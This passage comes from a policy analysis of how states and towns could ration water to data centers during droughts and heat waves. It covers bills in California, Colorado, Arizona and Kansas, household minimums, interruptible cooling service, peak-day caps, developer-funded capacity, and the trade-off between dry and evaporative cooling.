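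The levels come from the U.S. Drought Monitor, a national map of drought conditions, so they wouldn't change if a heat wave overwhelmed a treatment plant in a wet year. A data center approved in 2027 won't need a plan.

California requires a water supply assessment for many large projects as part of environmental review, but a 2025 law exempted "advanced manufacturing" from that review without defining the term. At least one large data center developer claimed the exemption, according to the Assembly committee. AB 2469 settles the issue by requiring an assessment for the data center itself.

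### A limit on water per kilowatt-hour

Colorado considered limiting how much water a data center could use per unit of electricity. Bean gives the standard in Senate Bill 26-102 as 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-102* (2026), an analysis of the bill as introduced, does not mention this number. That version would have required large data centers to use water-efficient technology, as determined by local governments. The bill changed during the session, and KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026) describes a version in which companies would have competed for two tax exemptions a year.

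None of the versions passed. On May 11, 2026, the committee voted 9 to 0 to postpone the bill indefinitely at the request of its sponsor, Senator Cathy Kipp, according to the Colorado Senate Committee on Transportation & Energy's *Bill Summary for SB26-102* (2026). TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* reports that Kipp said she would return with another bill in 2027.

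A limit of 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour would be strict enough to matter over a year. A data center with 100 megawatts of servers running constantly uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If the limit covered water consumed on site, it could consume an average of about 254,000 gallons a day.

An annual limit might not help at all on the hottest day. The data center in the heat-wave example has 100 megawatts of servers and withdraws an average of 300,000 gallons a day. If it evaporates 75% of that, it consumes 225,000 gallons a day and complies with the limit. But it still needs 1.8 million gallons on the peak day, which leaves the system 0.8 million gallons short. The limit could even make peaks sharper, because the easiest way to comply is to reserve evaporative cooling for the hottest weather.

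Arizona legislators' attempts to set stricter caps on cooling water also failed. Critics said that rigid limits ignored the state's extreme summer heat, according to the Western States Water Council's *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers* (2026). A cap has to apply on the peak day to keep demand within what the pipes can carry, but that is also when servers are hardest to cool. An operator can work within such a cap if it knows the limit before it designs the building.

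Other states have considered keeping data centers out of dry places. A Kansas bill would have barred new data centers of 10 megawatts or more from any county with a drought emergency in the previous three years. It failed, and statewide moratoriums proposed in 14 states have generally stalled. These measures, like Aurora's proposed ban on evaporative cooling, would keep new demand from worsening a shortage but would not determine which of a city's existing customers lose water first.

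### A guaranteed minimum for homes

A household minimum would let a town keep taking enough water for drinking, cooking and sanitation even if its right was too junior to yield any. California temporarily provided such a minimum in 2021, at 55 gallons per person. A permanent version would need to make the state protect this water when it curtailed rights and make the town reserve it for homes. Without the second requirement, the town could spread the protected water across all its customers, including a data center.

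Senior right holders would object that the state was taking their property, and courts in Colorado and Idaho would probably require the state to pay them. California avoids payment through its ban on unreasonable use, but that approach may not work elsewhere.

Paying the senior user for the water might cost less than it sounds. The minimum for 50,000 people over 90 days is about 760 acre-feet. At an assumed price of $1,000 an acre-foot, that water would cost $760,000, or about $15 a resident. But a farmer who lost an orchard would be owed much more than the price of the water, and a small town might not have the money during a drought. A state fund could pay the senior user at once and recover the cost later, perhaps from a fee on large water users.

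The state could also avoid much of the problem by applying the rule only to new rights and changes of use. For example, it could approve a data center's purchase of an 1890 farm right on the condition that cooling give way to nearby towns' basic needs. The buyer would know about the condition before paying. This approach would be harder in Colorado, whose water courts generally can't weigh the public interest.

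#### Preferences that work during a drought

A broader reform would add a use preference to prior appropriation, so that domestic use outranked older industrial rights whenever the state curtailed users. The wording would have to be precise. Texas courts, for example, held that the state's existing ranking of uses can't override priority dates, so the legislature would have to state that the ranking does override them, and probably provide for compensation.

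Like older rules, new proposals tend to apply only when a data center seeks approval. Idaho's findings apply when a data center seeks a water right. Outside the West, Anderson and Stellato report that a Tennessee bill pending in June 2026 would have regulators presume that residential access takes precedence over industrial use, but only when they review a data center's permit. Neither would determine whose water an official should shut off in a shortage years later.

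The preference would also have to separate domestic use from a city's other deliveries, as the Montana groundwater statute did. Otherwise, it would also protect a data center that gets its water from the city.

#### Standing rules for California

California could replace its emergency curtailment regulations with permanent ones that specify the triggers, the data and the household exemption in advance. The State Water Board could then act within days, instead of taking more than two months as it did on the upper Russian River in 2021.

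Faster curtailment would keep more water in the river for senior users, but it would not by itself put homes ahead of industry. A town with a junior right could lose its water sooner. That would change only if the permanent rules kept the exemption for basic needs, which senior users would be most likely to challenge. They could also object that a statewide formula can't account for conditions on each river. The board could answer by setting one procedure statewide and separate thresholds for each river. Neither of California's 2026 data center laws changes how the board curtails rights.

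### Cooling water that a utility can stop

Under mandatory interruptible service, a utility would sell water for evaporative cooling only if it could stop delivery in a shortage. The building's taps, toilets and fire sprinklers would keep a firm supply on a separate line. The rule would have to specify whether cooling is cut before or after lawn watering. In most towns it makes sense to cut lawn watering first, because a dry lawn does less harm than overheated servers. Cooling could then be cut before any limit on indoor household use.

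A utility that can legally set such terms could adopt the rule without waiting for the state. In Texas, each customer's share of a shortage depends on its entitlement. A contract for interruptible service might work better there than an ordinance, because the customer may be entitled to no water once the shortage begins.

Developers would object that no one will invest billions of dollars in a building that can lose its cooling. But the operator can plan a backup before construction, when it costs far less than adding one later. The data center in the heat-wave example could need 37 to 59 megawatts more power to run without water on the hottest day. A lower water price probably wouldn't cover that cost, so the developer would be paying mainly for permission to connect.

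Imposing the rule on existing customers would be harder, because many have firm contracts and cooling systems that can't work without water. A utility could begin with new connections and apply the rule to older sites when they expand or renew their contracts. That would do little in a town whose only data center already has a firm supply.

#### A limit for the hottest day

A peak-day limit is a narrower version of the same idea. The utility caps a data center's daily use, and the operator decides how to stay below the cap. In the heat-wave example, a cap of 1 MGD would close the whole gap.

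A cap on data centers' water use that stayed the same every day would reduce demand without changing who is cut first. To change the order, the cap would have to tighten in an emergency, for example when demand reached 90% of treatment capacity. Data centers could use stored water in a short emergency, but they would need dry cooling in a long drought.

### Who pays for the pipes?

Han and colleagues propose that developers fund the water capacity their data centers need, a goal they call "Pipe Neutral." At their estimate of $10 million to $40 million per MGD, a site with a peak of 1.8 MGD would owe $18 million to $72 million. If the utility added that capacity before the data center opened, the shortfall in the heat-wave example would not occur.

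California has adopted much of the idea in AB 2469, which requires the developer to pay the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage the water supplier finds necessary to serve the project. Legislators made that requirement severable, so the rest of the law would survive if a court struck the requirement down.

Treatment plants paid for by the developer would not increase the supply in a drought, when the town of 50,000 would still have 6 million gallons a day to share. The funding could even weaken households' position if the developer demanded firm service in return. The contract should therefore provide that the developer's money buys capacity for ordinary days, and a separate clause should set the developer's place in the order of cuts during a shortage.

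The arrangement also protects other customers' bills. The Assembly committee points to Newton County, Georgia, where water rates were reportedly set to rise 33% over two years instead of the typical 2% a year. Even with upfront payment, other customers' bills could still rise after a data center closes, because someone must maintain the oversized plant. A deposit or a minimum annual charge could cover that maintenance.

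#### Copying another town's rules

A small town may have one lawyer and no water planner when a developer arrives, so a model ordinance could save it time. Horwitt and Raffensperger (2026) offer one in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects*, based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They also want the public to be fully informed and to consent before a project goes ahead.

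Colorado's failed bill would have had the state publish model codes by June 2027, including rules on water offsets and conservation plans. Legislative staff estimated that consultants would cost $400,000. A narrower resolution in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, calls for publicly funded projects to offset all their on-site water use, according to Bean.

Most of these tools apply when a project seeks approval, as Tucson's rules do. A model ordinance would change the order of cuts only if it also had a shortage clause stating at which drought stage water use for cooling must fall, by how much and from what baseline. Without that clause, a town could copy every other provision and still cut water to its homes and its data center by the same percentage. A model rule written for a town with its own reservoir also may not suit one that depends on a canal or a single well.

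### Does dry cooling just move the problem?

Almost every reform that limits cooling water pushes data centers toward dry cooling, which uses more electricity. Generating that electricity also consumes water, which can offset some or all of the saving. In 2023, power plants consumed about twelve gallons of water supplying data centers with electricity for each gallon the data centers used on site. At that average, a data center that eliminated its on-site use but drew 8% more electricity would save almost no water.

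That calculation is less damaging than it looks. The average includes many sites that use little or no water, so a site that relies on evaporation would save much more than one gallon for every twelve. The Assembly committee also notes that off-site figures can mislead a community if the water comes from a different source. A town short of water has good reason to value a gallon in its own system more than one at a distant power plant.

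Air cooling uses extra power, which the grid still has to supply. A water utility and an electric utility that planned together could compare their capacity for the hottest day before approving a cooling design. The data center could use air cooling where the grid had spare capacity, or evaporative cooling where the water plant did. If neither expected to have any, the data center would have to agree to reduce its computing. Texas's audit of data centers' peak power and water use could supply some of the figures. But separate organizations usually run the two systems, and neither wants to solve the other's shortage. A contract with one emergency procedure, signed by both utilities and the data center's operator, would at least prevent contradictory orders.

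### Why not cut farms instead?

Opponents of new restrictions often point out that data centers use very little water compared with farms. The proposed data center in Imperial County would use roughly as much as a 160-acre farm. Efficiency rules for data centers will not refill Lake Mead, and a state that wants to save large volumes of water will have to find most of the savings in irrigation.

Cities can't easily turn a farm's water into tap water during a shortage. The farm may hold a senior right, its water may flow through a different canal, and a transfer can take months or years. A data center on city water shares pipes with homes, so the utility can redirect any water the data center gives up to those homes within hours.

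How much it helps to cut data centers first depends on the town. In Denver, shutting off every data center would have supplied at most about a twentieth of the savings the utility wanted in 2026. In The Dalles, if all of Google's water were interruptible and the company had a working backup, the city could lose more than a third of its supply before it had to cut anyone else.
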